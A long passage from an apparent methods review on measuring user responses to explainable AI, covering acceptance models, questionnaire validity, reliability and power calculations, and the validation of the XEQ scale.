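The average also depends on how many officers use each system. With these numbers, informative explanations raise average intention above 5.0 only if more than two thirds of the officers use the accurate system. A researcher could therefore make the same explanations appear to succeed rather than fail by testing more people on the accurate system. Testing only the accurate system doesn't solve the problem, because the persuasive text still scores higher, at 6.0 versus 5.6.

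The column of differences is more useful because it shows whether people want the good system more than the bad one, which an explanation should help with. To calculate it, a researcher needs at least two systems, or two sets of cases, whose quality is known in advance. Intention to use then becomes a reasonable part of an evaluation. Even so, officers might have spotted the bad system from one glaring example without understanding much about either model.

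A regression could mislead in the same way. Suppose all the officers with informative explanations agree that their system is explainable, because they can see how it weighs the factors, but only those with the accurate system want to use it. Perceived explainability would then have no relationship with intention, and a researcher who had hypothesised a positive coefficient would report that explainability doesn't matter, even though the explanations had helped officers judge whether their system was worth using.

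### Surveys that add explainability to the model

Several researchers have nonetheless looked for such a coefficient. *The effects of explainability and causability on perception, trust, and acceptance* (Shin, 2021) studied AI systems that recommend news articles. In Shin's model, causability, the term Holzinger and colleagues used for their scale, comes before explainability and helps determine which of its properties matter. Shin linked explanations of why an article was recommended with users' trust, and that trust with their later behaviour. Shin concludes that explanatory cues help increase trust and help users assess the quality of explanations. As the loan example shows, these two effects can conflict, because a user who can assess an explanation of a bad system ought to trust the system less.

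Wyrembeck's bachelor's thesis, *User Acceptance of Explainable AI* (2025), combined TAM with Shin's model in a survey about a credit decision. Usefulness and ease of use had little influence on intention, and other factors had more. Wyrembeck argues that acceptance models for XAI need additions such as trust, fairness and transparency.

A larger survey suggests the opposite about usefulness. Masimba, Chimbo and Maguraushe (2026), in *Adoption of Sustainable and Human-Centered Explainable AI in Higher Education*, extended UTAUT with five constructs: perceived explainability, trust, human-centredness, sustainability and fairness. They invited 400 students, drawn at random from course rosters at three Zimbabwean universities, and got 352 complete responses in February and March 2026. The questionnaire had 35 items on five-point scales. Four covered perceived explainability, which is how far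 students believe the AI's logic is transparent and feel able to interpret its outputs. The paper describes these items but does not print them.

| Predictor of intention to use AI | Standardised coefficient |
|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | 0.31 |
| Trust in AI | 0.28 |
| Perceived explainability | 0.19 |
| Perceived human-centredness | 0.16 |
| Effort expectancy | 0.14 |
| Perceived fairness | 0.13 |
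| Facilitating conditions | 0.12 |
| Perceived sustainability | 0.11 |
| Social influence | 0.09 |

All nine coefficients were statistically significant, and together the predictors explained 68.4% of the variance in intention. Usefulness was the strongest predictor, as in the original UTAUT studies but not in Wyrembeck's thesis. The difference may come from the settings. Students use AI tools to get coursework done, so usefulness is an obvious reason to choose one, whereas someone considering a credit decision may care more about its fairness.

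The 0.19 means that, among students who gave similar answers on the other eight predictors, those who found AI more explainable were more willing to use it. Masimba and colleagues call explainability a core driver of adoption and advise developers to build interfaces that show how a system reached its output. But the students reported their general impressions rather than comparing AI tools with and without explanations. A student who found a chatbot's answers fluent might have rated it highly explainable without ever seeing an account of how it worked.

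### When both answers come from the same questionnaire

The students also reported their perceptions and intentions in a single sitting. Answers that people give in the same way at the same time tend to correlate for that reason alone, which researchers call common-method bias. For example, a student may agree with most statements regardless of content, or may like AI in general and rate its explainability, fairness and sustainability highly without having thought much about any of them.

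Suppose that a habit of agreeing accounts for 20% of the variation in each score, and that explainability and intention are otherwise unrelated. The two scores will still correlate at 0.20. If all nine predictors share the habit to the same degree and have no other connection with intention, the regression will spread its effect over them and give each a coefficient of about 0.08.

That is almost as large as the 0.09 for social influence in the Zimbabwean survey, but less than half the 0.19 for explainability. On these assumptions, the habit would produce an R² of only about 14%, so it couldn't account for most of the 68.4% either. But the 20% is invented, and a general liking for AI could add to the effect. Masimba and colleagues checked how much the predictors overlapped and found the overlap acceptable, but that check doesn't detect a habit that inflates the predictors and the outcome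 together. They report no test for common-method bias.

The relationship could also run from intention to explainability. Students who already use AI every week are used to its answers and may feel that they follow its reasoning. Students who have decided against it may call it a black box partly to justify their decision. A regression on one survey would give much the same coefficient in either case, so the arrow from explainability to intention in the published diagram comes from the theory, not the data.

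Venkatesh and colleagues had stronger evidence for the link from intention to use. They measured employees' intention first and then their actual use of the software over the following period, so a habit of agreeing with statements couldn't produce the correlation. The evidence for the links from beliefs to intention came from questionnaires that people completed in one sitting. XAI researchers who add explainability to UTAUT add it to this less secure part of the model.

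An experiment that randomly assigned students to see explanations or not would show whether the explanations change intention. The coefficient for perceived explainability would still need careful interpretation, because students' opinions of the explanations would not be randomly assigned. Two students who see the same explanation and rate it differently probably also differ in how much they like AI.

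### When intention to use is worth measuring

An explanation can't help people who won't use the system it explains. Mangold and colleagues recommend that all applied XAI user studies measure intention to use, but found that fewer than a quarter of the studies they reviewed did so. They argue that people can like a system and still not adopt it, for example because it doesn't fit their goals. They consider the omission less serious in controlled experiments about cause and effect, where nobody plans to deploy the system.

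In the original UTAUT data, intention to use a system predicted later use about equally well among employees who could choose whether to use it and those who could not, with coefficients of 0.61 and 0.58. Few XAI questionnaires have comparable evidence that their scores predict behaviour. A hospital deciding whether to buy an explainable diagnostic tool needs to know whether its doctors would use it, so it makes sense to measure their intention, preferably after a few weeks of use rather than a one-hour demonstration.

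However, the hospital could not tell from a low score what to change. Venkatesh and Bala (2008) say that one of the most common criticisms of TAM is its lack of practical guidance. They quote the information systems researcher Alan Dennis, who imagined telling a manager that technology must be useful and easy to use, and expected the reply "Duh!" This lack of guidance is an even bigger problem for designers of explanations. Doctors might avoid the tool because its explanations are confusing, or because the explanations are clear and show that the tool relies on the wrong part of the scan. The hospital should fix the explanations in the first case and return the tool in the second, but the intention items give the same low score in both.

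## Why researchers write their own questions, and what it costs

Questionnaires about usability and technology acceptance reveal little about the quality of an explanation, so researchers who want to measure it usually write their own questions, often with good reason. The drawbacks are easy to overlook because a hastily written question yields an average and a p-value just as a validated scale does.

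### How common the practice is

Mangold and colleagues checked the questionnaires in their 65 studies, construct by construct.

| What researchers measured | Questionnaires | Validated |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 28 | 4 |
| Understandability of the system | 18 | 5 |
| Usefulness of the system | 16 | 5 |
| Transparency of the system | 7 | 0 |
| Usefulness of the explanation | 17 | 1 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 15 | 1 |

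The four questionnaires counted as validated for trust include some that were only partially validated. Across all rows, 16 of 101 questionnaires count as validated, although many of the 65 studies must appear in several rows. The share is about 20% (14 of 69) for questionnaires about the system, but only about 6% (2 of 32) for questionnaires about the explanation, which is what distinguishes XAI studies from other studies of software.

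The share in the whole literature may be even lower. Mangold and colleagues excluded papers that didn't explain their methods clearly enough to show what the researchers had measured, and those researchers were probably no more careful about validation.

Other reviews suggest a similar pattern, but they counted different things. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (2024) covered 73 papers that compared at least two conditions, such as an explanation and no explanation. Only 19 used a questionnaire or other evaluation framework that also appeared elsewhere in the sample. This is a count of shared measures rather than validated ones, so it would leave out a well-tested scale that only one team used and include a poor scale that two teams used.

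Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 82 studies and report that most researchers wrote their own questionnaires and almost none reused questions from an earlier study. They didn't count how many questionnaires were validated. To measure cognitive load, the mental effort that a task takes, five studies used the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, and nine used questionnaires tailored to the study.

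In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 articles on systems such as search engines and recommenders. They call for more validated instruments and cite the System Causability Scale as an example, although the paper that introduced it reported one doctor's ratings of one tool. A reviewer who accepts that as validation will count many more questionnaires as validated than a strict reviewer will.

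So there is no single percentage to quote. The reviews aren't independent either, since they searched some of the same databases and probably share papers. Still, none found that validated questionnaires were the norm.

### What home-made questions look like

The simplest ad hoc item is a single statement. According to *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)*, Cheng and colleagues asked people to rate "I understand the algorithm". They defined understanding as the ability to identify what drives the algorithm's actions and anticipate how a change in the situation would alter its predictions. The statement doesn't include this definition, so each respondent decides what understanding means. Cheng and colleagues also tested whether people could do these things, which many researchers don't.

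Cai and colleagues used the statement "I understand what the system is thinking" in a study of a drawing game. Someone who knows exactly how the software works might reasonably disagree, because they don't believe that it thinks. The statement in the loan example, "I understand how the AI made this recommendation", comes from a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people estimated the fat content of meals.

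Researchers also give similar questions different labels. Guesmi and colleagues asked "How good do you think this explanation is?" and took the answers as a sign of satisfaction. Mohseni and colleagues asked how well an AI had explained its classification of an image, and called the result explanation quality. The *Overview* lists "The app provides good medical recommendations for me" as a measure of perceived explanation quality, although a patient could agree with that statement without having read an explanation.

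Other researchers assemble a set of statements from several sources. Zhang and colleagues include a study of a tutoring system that gives students hints and explains why it gave them. The researchers combined items from a published usability questionnaire with items from earlier XAI studies to produce nine statements about the hints. They grouped these under usefulness, intrusiveness, and understanding and trust. The intrusiveness items suit the setting because a hint or an explanation can distract a student from learning. The understanding and trust items are less convincing as a scale, because a student may understand why a hint appeared and still consider it a bad hint, and an average of the two answers would hide that.

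Basing new items on a respected source doesn't make them safer to use. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, Sunny (2025) had 15 people play a loan approval game under one of four conditions, from no explanation to an interactive one. They rated explainability on items about correctness, completeness, coherence and usefulness in context. Sunny derived these items from a framework by Nauta and colleagues, which Sunny calls COP-12 and Mangold and colleagues call Co-12. The framework lists desirable properties of explanations and comes from a review that mainly concerned evaluation without users. It can help a researcher decide what to ask about, but it provides no evidence about how people answer.

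In technical evaluations, an explanation is correct if it accurately describes how the model works. Study participants playing a loan game can't look inside the model, so they can only rate whether the explanation seems correct.

Explainability ratings averaged 4.15 out of 5 with interactive explanations and 2.81 with no explanation. People who saw no explanation may have rated how clear the recommendation was, or chosen low numbers because there was nothing to rate. In either case, the two averages don't measure the same thing, so the gap between them doesn't show how much better the interactive explanation was.

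### Why researchers don't use an existing scale

One reason researchers write their own questions is that existing scales combine properties they want to measure separately. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues point out that the SUS, TAM, UTAUT and Robert Hoffman's satisfaction scale for explanations each cover several properties, and they see the single overall score as a drawback. Some of the healthcare studies used such a questionnaire and then reported the answers question by question, presumably because the researchers couldn't learn what they wanted from the total. A team that only wants to know whether doctors thought a chart contained too much information has little use for a total that also reflects whether the doctors liked it.

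Explanations also differ greatly between fields. One clinical study in the same review included the statement "The scatterplot with all patients is easy to interpret". Zhang and colleagues found a study of heating and ventilation equipment in which people judged whether an explanation represented the actual fault. No general scale could include such specific items, but the answers may be what the designers most need to know.

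Researchers can need different questions even for two financial systems. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* describes interviews about two systems, one for assessing credit applications and one for detecting fraudulent claims. Both gave staff a score and a list of the most important factors. Fraud staff found the list insufficient because they needed to combine the factors into a plausible story of how the fraud had happened. Credit staff didn't mention this need, probably because approving credit already involves checking one factor after another. A satisfaction scale might have shown that the fraud staff were unhappy, but it wouldn't have shown that they were missing an account of how the fraud had happened.

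Participants also have limited time. Suppose a bank wants its officers to rate four kinds of explanation for trust, satisfaction, understanding, usefulness and transparency. With a six-item scale for each construct, every officer has to give 120 answers, compared with 20 if each construct has a single item. At five seconds an answer, the scales take ten minutes and the single items less than two, not counting the time needed to look at the explanations. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues advise researchers to rank the properties they care about and to check beforehand that participants will have time to answer the questions.

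Validating a new scale takes far more people than most teams can find. The healthcare studies had 34.5 participants on average, and 21 of the 41 purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer. Answers from 16 radiologists can't provide useful evidence about how ten new items relate to one another. Recruiting more specialists is slow, and Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues consider online panels expensive or not necessarily trustworthy. Validation is also a project in itself, and most teams set out to study something else. In the *Overview*, 69% of the studies mainly investigated ideas about explanations, while 24% were about evaluation methods.

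These reasons don't fully explain why researchers write their own questions. Established trust scales have been available for years, but only 4 of the 28 trust questionnaires that Mangold and colleagues found were even partially validated. Cognitive load isn't specific to explanations, and the NASA questionnaire has only six questions, so it is hard to see what researchers gained by replacing it in most of the nine healthcare studies. Some researchers probably don't know the existing scales, or don't think the choice matters much.

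### Results that nobody can compare

*Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* tried to determine whether giving people an explanation is better than giving them none. Some studies found a benefit, some found none, and others found one only on certain measures, for certain users, or for certain types of explanation. Researchers could learn a lot from these differences about when explanations work, but the questionnaires could also have caused them.

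Suppose two banks test the same feature chart with their loan officers. At the first bank, officers rate "I trust this AI", and the chart raises the average rating. At the second, they rate "I would follow this AI's recommendation without checking it", and the chart has no effect. The chart might have produced the same two results at a single bank that used both items, since people can trust a system and still want to check it. A reader might instead attribute the difference to the second bank having more sceptical officers or more complicated loans.

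A common scale helps only if researchers use it unchanged. Four papers in the same review used Hoffman's satisfaction scale, but none used it in its original form. Two kept eight of its nine items, one kept five, and the fourth didn't report which items it used.

Ad hoc items are much less of a problem within a single randomised experiment, because both groups answer the same question. The team that writes its own item saves time, and most of the resulting difficulty falls on whoever later tries to combine the results with those of other studies.

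### Choosing the measure after seeing the data

*Measurement Schmeasurement* (Flake and Fried, 2020) uses the term "questionable measurement practices" for decisions that raise doubts about the validity of a study's measures and so about its conclusions. These include failing to report how a measure was built or scored. Researchers can do these things without intending to mislead anyone, because many seem reasonable at the time.

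Home-made questionnaires leave a lot of room for such decisions. The researcher in the loan example might write five statements about understanding and find that their average shows no effect of the explanation. The researcher could then drop one statement for being a little ambiguous and move another, which seems to be more about trust, to a different score. If the average of the remaining three shows a significant effect, the paper would describe a three-item measure of understanding. A researcher can form 31 different averages from five items, counting single items, and readers who see only one can't know how many others the researcher tried.

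Testing the items separately causes a similar problem. If an explanation has no effect and the answers to the five items are unrelated, the chance that at least one item shows a significant effect at the usual 5% level is about 23%. Answers to similar questions tend to be related, which lowers the chance, but it remains above 5%.

A validated scale normally comes with a scoring rule, as the SUS does, so readers can notice when a study departs from it. Home-made items have no such rule, but researchers can fix this without validating anything by publishing the items, the scoring and the main comparison before they collect data. That prevents them from picking a convenient score afterwards, although it doesn't show that the score measures understanding.

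### How noise hides an effect

Random error in the answers makes real effects harder to find. Suppose a new explanation raises officers' sense of understanding by half a point on average, and scores measured without error would have a standard deviation of 1 point within each group. Researchers often express an effect as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so the true *d* here is 0.5.

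Real answers also depend on how an officer happened to read the statement, or on whether a 3 or a 4 seemed closer at that moment. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between people. If it is 0.5, random error contributes as much variance as the real differences do. The variance doubles from 1 to 2, so the standard deviation rises to √2, or about 1.41. Random error doesn't change the average difference, which is still half a point, but *d* is now only 0.5 ÷ 1.41, or about 0.35. In general:

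observed *d* = true *d* × √reliability

This matters for how many people the study needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the 5% level, a researcher needs approximately this many people in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

With a perfectly reliable measure and a *d* of 0.5, the study needs about 63 officers per group. With a reliability of 0.5, it needs about 126. A team that planned for the true effect and recruited 63 per group, but used the less reliable measure, would have only about a 51% chance of detecting that the explanation works.

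Asking more questions can be cheaper than recruiting more officers. According to the Spearman-Brown formula, a standard result in test theory, the average of *k* equally good items that measure the same thing has this reliability, where *r* is the reliability of one item:

*k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Four items with a reliability of 0.5 each therefore have a combined reliability of 0.8. The observed *d* rises to about 0.45, so the study needs about 79 officers per group instead of the 126 it needs with a single item. This only works if the items all measure the same thing, and, as with the five readability statements, that may not be what the researcher wanted to measure.

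The reliability of 0.5 is an assumption, because a researcher who asks a single question once can't estimate its reliability from the answers. If the two groups give similar ratings, the explanation may have had no effect, or the question may have been too noisy to detect one.

Unreliable measures are most damaging in studies with small samples of experts. With eight doctors in each of two groups, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the observed *d* is about 1.5. If the measure's reliability is 0.5, the true effect would have to be above 2, which is very large. Having each doctor try both versions usually requires fewer people, but noisy answers still increase the number needed.

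Noise also makes studies harder to compare. Suppose two teams test explanations with the same true effect of 0.5, one using a single item with a reliability of 0.5 and the other using a scale with a reliability of 0.9. On average, the first team will find a *d* of 0.35 and the second 0.47. Someone who converted both results to *d* to compare them across questionnaires might therefore conclude that the second explanation was better.

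### When a home-made question is good enough

Some questions don't need a validation study. Researchers who vary an explanation have to know whether participants noticed it, because if half of them never saw it, researchers can't use a scale to measure how good it was. They can ask participants directly, which is a form of manipulation check. Zhang and colleagues list studies that did so.

Mangold and colleagues found 19 questionnaires about participants' expertise in the field of the study, of which one was partially validated. The lack of validation matters less here than it does for trust, even though the figures look worse, because researchers can ask about plain facts instead. They know of no validated questionnaire that measures expertise across fields. They suggest that researchers could ask how many years someone has worked in a position, which a radiologist, for example, can answer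 without interpreting anything.

Narrow questions about a design can also be used on their own, as long as researchers take the answers literally. If most doctors disagree that the scatterplot is easy to interpret, the designers should probably change it. If most doctors agree, the designers have learned that the plot seems easy to read, but not that doctors understand the model. The same clinical study covered that with a separate statement about understanding when and why the system might give a wrong recommendation.

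Early in a project, researchers may not yet know what to measure. The fraud investigators' need for a coherent story came out in interviews, and a team starting with a validated satisfaction scale could easily have missed it. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues recommend a thorough qualitative study when few experts are available, because they consider it more informative than a quantitative study with a handful of people. Rough questions do no harm at this stage if nobody presents the averages as a test of the explanation.

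Researchers can also use both kinds of question in one study. A bank could use a validated scale for the construct its main conclusion depends on and write its own items about details of the design. If the scale takes too long to complete after every explanation, officers could complete it only after the last explanation, which would be chosen at random.

### What to report about home-made items

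Many papers leave out basic information. Zhang and colleagues complain of unclear procedures and unspecified measures, and they found three studies that evaluated "explainability" without saying which aspect. They recommend standard reporting guidelines. Flake and Fried offer questions that can serve as a start, including what the construct is, why the researchers chose the measure, how they turned answers into scores, whether they modified an existing scale, and whether they created the measure on the fly.

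In the loan example, a researcher who followed this advice would first define the construct, perhaps as officers' own sense that they know why the AI recommended a refusal. The researcher would then report the exact statement, the instructions, and the label of every point on the rating scale. Papers can get these details wrong. The appendix to Sunny's paper, for example, describes the trust items as five-point items that run from 1 to 7, but lists the answer options from 5 to 1.

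In the paper, the researcher would also explain that the statement came unchanged from Buçinca and colleagues' study of meals, and that they know of no separate evidence about what it measures in loan decisions. If they had changed even a few words, they would give both versions. They would report when officers answered and whether the officers were rating the explanation, the AI or the whole website.

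Readers also need to see every item the officers answered, including those the researcher later dropped, and the reason for dropping them. If several items form a score, the researcher should explain how they calculated it and which items are scored in reverse, and estimate the score's reliability. For a single item, the number of people who chose each answer is more useful than an average, since the average can be 4.1 even when 45 people chose 1.

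A short pilot is also worth reporting. The researcher could take an afternoon to ask five or ten officers to explain in their own words what the statement means and why they chose their answer. This would show if half of them thought the question was about how clearly the explanation was written, though it can't validate the item.

The claims should then match the evidence. The difference in ratings shows that officers who saw the chart agreed more strongly that they understood the recommendation. Nobody tested what the officers understood, so the ratings don't show that the chart improved understanding.

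Finally, publishing the anonymous answers to each item lets other researchers examine the item later and combine data from several small studies. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues list the questions they found in the healthcare studies, sorted by the property each one measures. A researcher who has room for only one question can at least take it from that list, so that others can compare their results in the next study.

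## How a new explanation scale is validated, step by step

Researchers can follow a fairly standard procedure to turn their own questions into a validated scale. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018) describes it in nine steps, and *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* (Stefana, Damiani and colleagues, 2025) divides much the same work into 18. Both guides come from health and psychology, but the procedure works the same way for explanations. The XAI Experience Quality (XEQ) Scale is a good example to follow through the steps, because its developers in iSee, a European research project, completed most of them and published enough figures for readers to check.

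### Defining the construct

The researcher first has to define what the scale will measure and check that no existing scale already measures it. The XEQ team starts from the "XAI experience", its term for the whole course of a person's interaction with a system to learn about it. For example, a loan applicant might ask a chatbot why the bank refused the loan, read a list of factors, and then ask what income would have been enough. The quality of the experience is how well it satisfies the person's explanation needs. The team argues that earlier measures mostly deal with single explanations and so miss the quality of the whole experience.

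An applicant who only wanted reassurance and got it had an excellent experience by this definition, even if they learned nothing about the model.

Many constructs have several parts, called dimensions. According to Boateng and colleagues, researchers can either define these in advance from theory or derive them later from statistical analysis. The XEQ team did something in between, assigning the items by consensus to four dimensions (learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement) after expert review but before analysing the pilot.

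### Collecting items

Items can come from earlier scales and other literature, or from interviews with the people who will answer them. Boateng and colleagues recommend using both sources and starting with at least twice as many items as the final scale needs. Stefana and colleagues recommend three to four times as many.

The XEQ team started with 32 items and ended with 18. It took the initial items from the literature, including the System Causability Scale, and added some of its own. The team describes no interviews with users at this stage, so if applicants need something from an explanation that researchers have never written about, the pool probably has no item for it.

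### Asking experts

Next, experts judge whether each item belongs in the scale. The XEQ team showed 13 XAI experts videos of three invented experiences: a student using a course chatbot, an auditor examining a welfare system, and a clinician using a system that finds fractures in X-rays. The experts then rated every item for relevance and clarity.

The item-level content validity index (I-CVI) is the share of experts who find an item relevant:

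I-CVI = experts who rate the item relevant ÷ all experts

Four XEQ items scored 0.77, meaning that ten of the 13 experts endorsed each one. *Development and evaluation of the content validity, practicability and feasibility*, a study of an assessment system for dementia care, gives 0.78 as the usual minimum for a panel of more than five. The team kept the four items so that it could examine them in the pilot. That seems reasonable, since one more expert's endorsement would have raised any of them to 0.85.

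Some experts might agree by luck. A corrected index, the modified kappa, starts from the probability that exactly this many experts would approve the item if each had tossed a coin. *Structured Supportive Dentistry Intervention Manual for the Oral Complications* gives the formulas, where *N* is the number of experts and *A* the number who approve:

chance agreement = *N*! ÷ (*A*! × (*N* − *A*)!) × 0.5^*N*

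kappa = (I-CVI − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With 10 of 13, chance agreement is 286 ÷ 8,192, or 0.035, and kappa is 0.76, so luck explains very little of the agreement. *Cross-cultural adaptation and psychometric evaluation of the artificial intelligence learning intention scale* sets the cut-off for an excellent kappa at 0.74, which this result passes, although the same ten votes fail the 0.78 test. These cut-offs are conventions, so a near miss means little.

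Researchers can summarise the whole scale in two ways. The first is the average I-CVI, which was 0.88 across the 18 items, slightly below the 0.90 that the XEQ team took as its baseline but above the 0.80 that some researchers accept. The second is the share of items that every expert approved, which was 4 of 18, or 0.22. This low score is less worrying for a large panel, because unanimity becomes less likely as experts are added. If each expert independently has a 90% chance of approving a good item, a panel of five will be unanimous about 59% of the time and a panel of 13 only about 25%.

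Neither index shows what content the scale lost when the team discarded 14 items. They included items on adjusting the level of detail, asking for more detail, and being able to express one's explanation needs. These were the items most clearly about interaction, which was the reason for building a new scale. The team also discarded "The experience improved my engagement with the system", yet one of the four dimensions is called engagement. Its three items cover whether the explanations were consistent and timely and whether the experience progressed sensibly.

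The team reworded seven of the surviving items after the review, mostly to make them clearer. But "The experience showed me how accurate the system is" appears to have become "The information presented showed me that the AI system performs well", which means something different. A loan officer who learned from an explanation that the model was bad could agree with the first version but would have to disagree with the second. The experts approved the old wording, so a change like this calls for another round of review.

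### Asking the people who will answer

Boateng and colleagues recommend cognitive interviews to learn how respondents, such as welfare applicants, will read a statement, because experts on XAI can't tell a researcher this. In these interviews, people answer the draft questions and say aloud how they arrived at each answer. Boateng and colleagues suggest 5 to 15 interviews over two or three rounds, stopping when few new problems turn up.

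A single interview could be very useful for testing an item such as "The experience was consistent with my expectations". An applicant who expected a vague brush-off and got one could honestly agree with it. The XEQ team asked pilot participants whether the items were clear and invited comments. This would catch confusing wording but not this problem, because the applicant finds the statement clear.

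### The pilot

The researcher then needs answers from many people like the intended respondents. A common rule of thumb is ten people per item, or 180 people for 18 items. Others recommend 200 to 300 people regardless of the number of items. Boateng and colleagues cite a grading in which a sample of 100 is poor, 200 fair, 300 good and 500 very good.

The XEQ team reports a pilot with 238 people. An earlier account of the same pilot gave 203, with identical averages and reliability. The difference equals the 35 people who took part in a retest, so the main results are probably based on 203 people.

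The pilot used two invented applications. CourseAssist was a chatbot that helps new students choose courses, and AssistHub was a website that tells people the outcome of their application for welfare benefits. Each had a relatively good version and a deliberately poor one, with worse explanations and less smooth interaction. The team recruited students for CourseAssist and, for AssistHub, people in social or affordable rented housing who had part-time work or none. The AssistHub participants were closer to the application's intended users than participants in most online studies are.

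Each pilot participant watched a recording of one version and rated the 18 statements from 1 to 5, so nobody had the kind of interactive experience that the scale is for. Participants had to imagine their answer to the item about whether the experience helped to complete the intended task.

### Do the answers go together?

Researchers usually first check how strongly each item correlates with the total score. In the XEQ pilot, these correlations ran from 0.62 to 0.85, all above the team's minimum of 0.5. Each total includes the item itself, which raises the correlation slightly. Boateng and colleagues prefer to leave the item out, though with 18 items the difference is small.

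The best known measure of internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items it is:

alpha = *k* ÷ (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score)

If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total score equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. The more the items rise and fall together, the larger the variance of the total and the closer alpha gets to 1. The XEQ Scale's alpha is 0.956, above the 0.70 that many researchers accept.

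Much of that figure comes from having 18 items. Take items that each have a variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.4 between every pair. Four of them have a total variance of 4 + 12 × 0.4 = 8.8:

alpha = 4 ÷ 3 × (1 − 4 ÷ 8.8) = 0.73

Eighteen of them have a total variance of 18 + 306 × 0.4 = 140.4:

alpha = 18 ÷ 17 × (1 − 18 ÷ 140.4) = 0.92

The items are no better in the second case. There are just more of them.

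If the 18 XEQ items have roughly equal variances, an alpha of 0.956 implies an average correlation between items of about 0.55. Stefana and colleagues recommend 0.30 to 0.50, because items that correlate too strongly add length but little content. By this standard, the XEQ items are consistent enough and may be a bit repetitive. All 18 are also favourable statements, so people who tend to agree with everything raise the correlations.

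A scale can have a high alpha even if it measures more than one thing. Suppose nine items are about readability and nine are about trust, and any two items correlate at 0.6 if they are in the same group and at zero if they are not. Alpha for all 18 items is still 0.88, though the total score mixes two unrelated constructs.

### How many things does the scale measure?

Factor analysis addresses that question by treating each answer as partly the result of one or more unobserved factors. It estimates how strongly each item depends on each factor, which is called the item's loading. With a single factor and standardised scores, the correlation between two items should be the product of their loadings, so items that load at 0.8 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.48.

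In an exploratory factor analysis, the researcher doesn't specify the number of factors beforehand. A common guide to that number is the eigenvalue, which measures how much variance a factor or component accounts for, in units of one item's variance. The eigenvalues of 18 items therefore add up to 18. If every pair of items correlates at 0.55, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 17 × 0.55, or about 10.4, and each of the others is 0.45. A graph of these eigenvalues drops steeply after the first point and then runs flat.

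The XEQ team used principal component analysis, which is related to factor analysis but summarises all the variance in the answers rather than only the part that items share. The eigenvalues fell sharply after the first and then levelled off, so the team concluded that one overarching factor, XAI experience quality, ran through the whole scale. Stefana and colleagues would add a parallel analysis, which compares the eigenvalues with those from random data, but the drop was so sharp that it would probably lead to the same conclusion.

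The loadings on this factor show what the scale mostly measures.

| Item, shortened | Experts who found it relevant | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| Answered all my explanation needs | 10 of 13 | 0.84 |
| Helped to complete the task | 11 of 13 | 0.82 |
| Helped me understand the AI's reliability | 13 of 13 | 0.63 |
| The explanations were consistent | 13 of 13 | 0.61 |
| Improved my understanding of how the AI works | 12 of 13 | 0.59 |

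The item closest to the team's definition narrowly failed the expert review but has the highest loading of all 18, which is good evidence for the scale and supports the decision to keep the item. The item on understanding how the AI works has the lowest loading. A researcher who shortened the scale by dropping the weakest item would therefore stop measuring what many people would consider the purpose of an explanation.

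### Confirming the structure on new people

An exploratory analysis finds whatever patterns are in the data, including those that arise by chance from who took part. In a confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher states in advance which items belong to which factor and tests how well that model reproduces the observed correlations. Boateng and colleagues recommend running the confirmatory analysis on an independent sample or, failing that, on answers that the same people give months later.

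The XEQ team ran both analyses on the same pilot data from 203 people. Splitting the sample would have left about 100 people for each analysis, but a model derived from a set of answers tends to fit those answers, so this was a weak test of the model.

Fit indices summarise how well a model reproduces the data. Boateng and colleagues list these thresholds:

| Index | What it reflects | Good fit |
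|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | Misfit per degree of freedom | 0.06 or less |
| CFI and TLI | Improvement over a model in which no items are related | 0.95 or more |
| SRMR | Average gap between observed and predicted correlations | 0.08 or less |

Two of them are easy to calculate from the chi-square statistic (χ²), which grows as the model's predictions get worse:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) ÷ (df × (*N* − 1))]

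CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) ÷ (χ² of the unrelated model − its df)

Here *N* is the number of people and df is the degrees of freedom, the number of variances and covariances in the data minus the number of values the model estimates. Eighteen items have 171 variances and covariances, and a one-factor model estimates 18 loadings and 18 error variances, which leaves 135 degrees of freedom. With 203 people, a hypothetical χ² of 300 would give an RMSEA of 0.078. If the model with no relationships between items had a χ² of 2,800 and 153 degrees of freedom, CFI would be 0.94. Both figures narrowly miss the thresholds, so a researcher would then look for the items that contribute most to the poor fit.

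The XEQ team reports loadings but no fit indices, so readers can't tell how well the one-factor model fits. The missing indices also undermine the claim that the scale has four dimensions. The team tested a four-factor model, found that every item loaded at 0.5 or more on its assigned factor, and concluded that the four dimensions underpin the overall dimension.

That result would appear even if the four dimensions didn't exist, because every item already loads at 0.59 or more on the single factor. Somebody could sort the 18 items alphabetically, cut the list into four groups and fit a four-factor model. If one factor underlies all the answers, each group's factor will be that same factor, and the loadings will again be high enough to pass.

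A comparison of models would count as evidence. Boateng and colleagues describe how Pushpanathan and colleagues tested an existing sleep questionnaire for people with Parkinson's disease. They fitted a one-factor model, a three-factor model, and a bifactor model, in which each item depends on a general factor and one specific factor. Only the bifactor model fitted satisfactorily, and they warned against relying on the total score. The XEQ Scale may well have the same structure, with a strong general factor and four weaker ones, but loadings alone can't establish it.

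The team suggests that designers use the scale's average for each dimension to see what needs improvement, and it calculates a system's overall score as the average of the four dimension scores. Engagement has three items and utility has six, so each engagement item counts twice as much as each utility item. That weighting could be justified if the dimensions were distinct. If one general impression drives all the answers, the weighting is arbitrary, and a low utility score doesn't show that utility in particular needs improvement. Validating one scale isn't enough to establish whether such constructs can be separated at all.

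### Do people answer the same way a month later?

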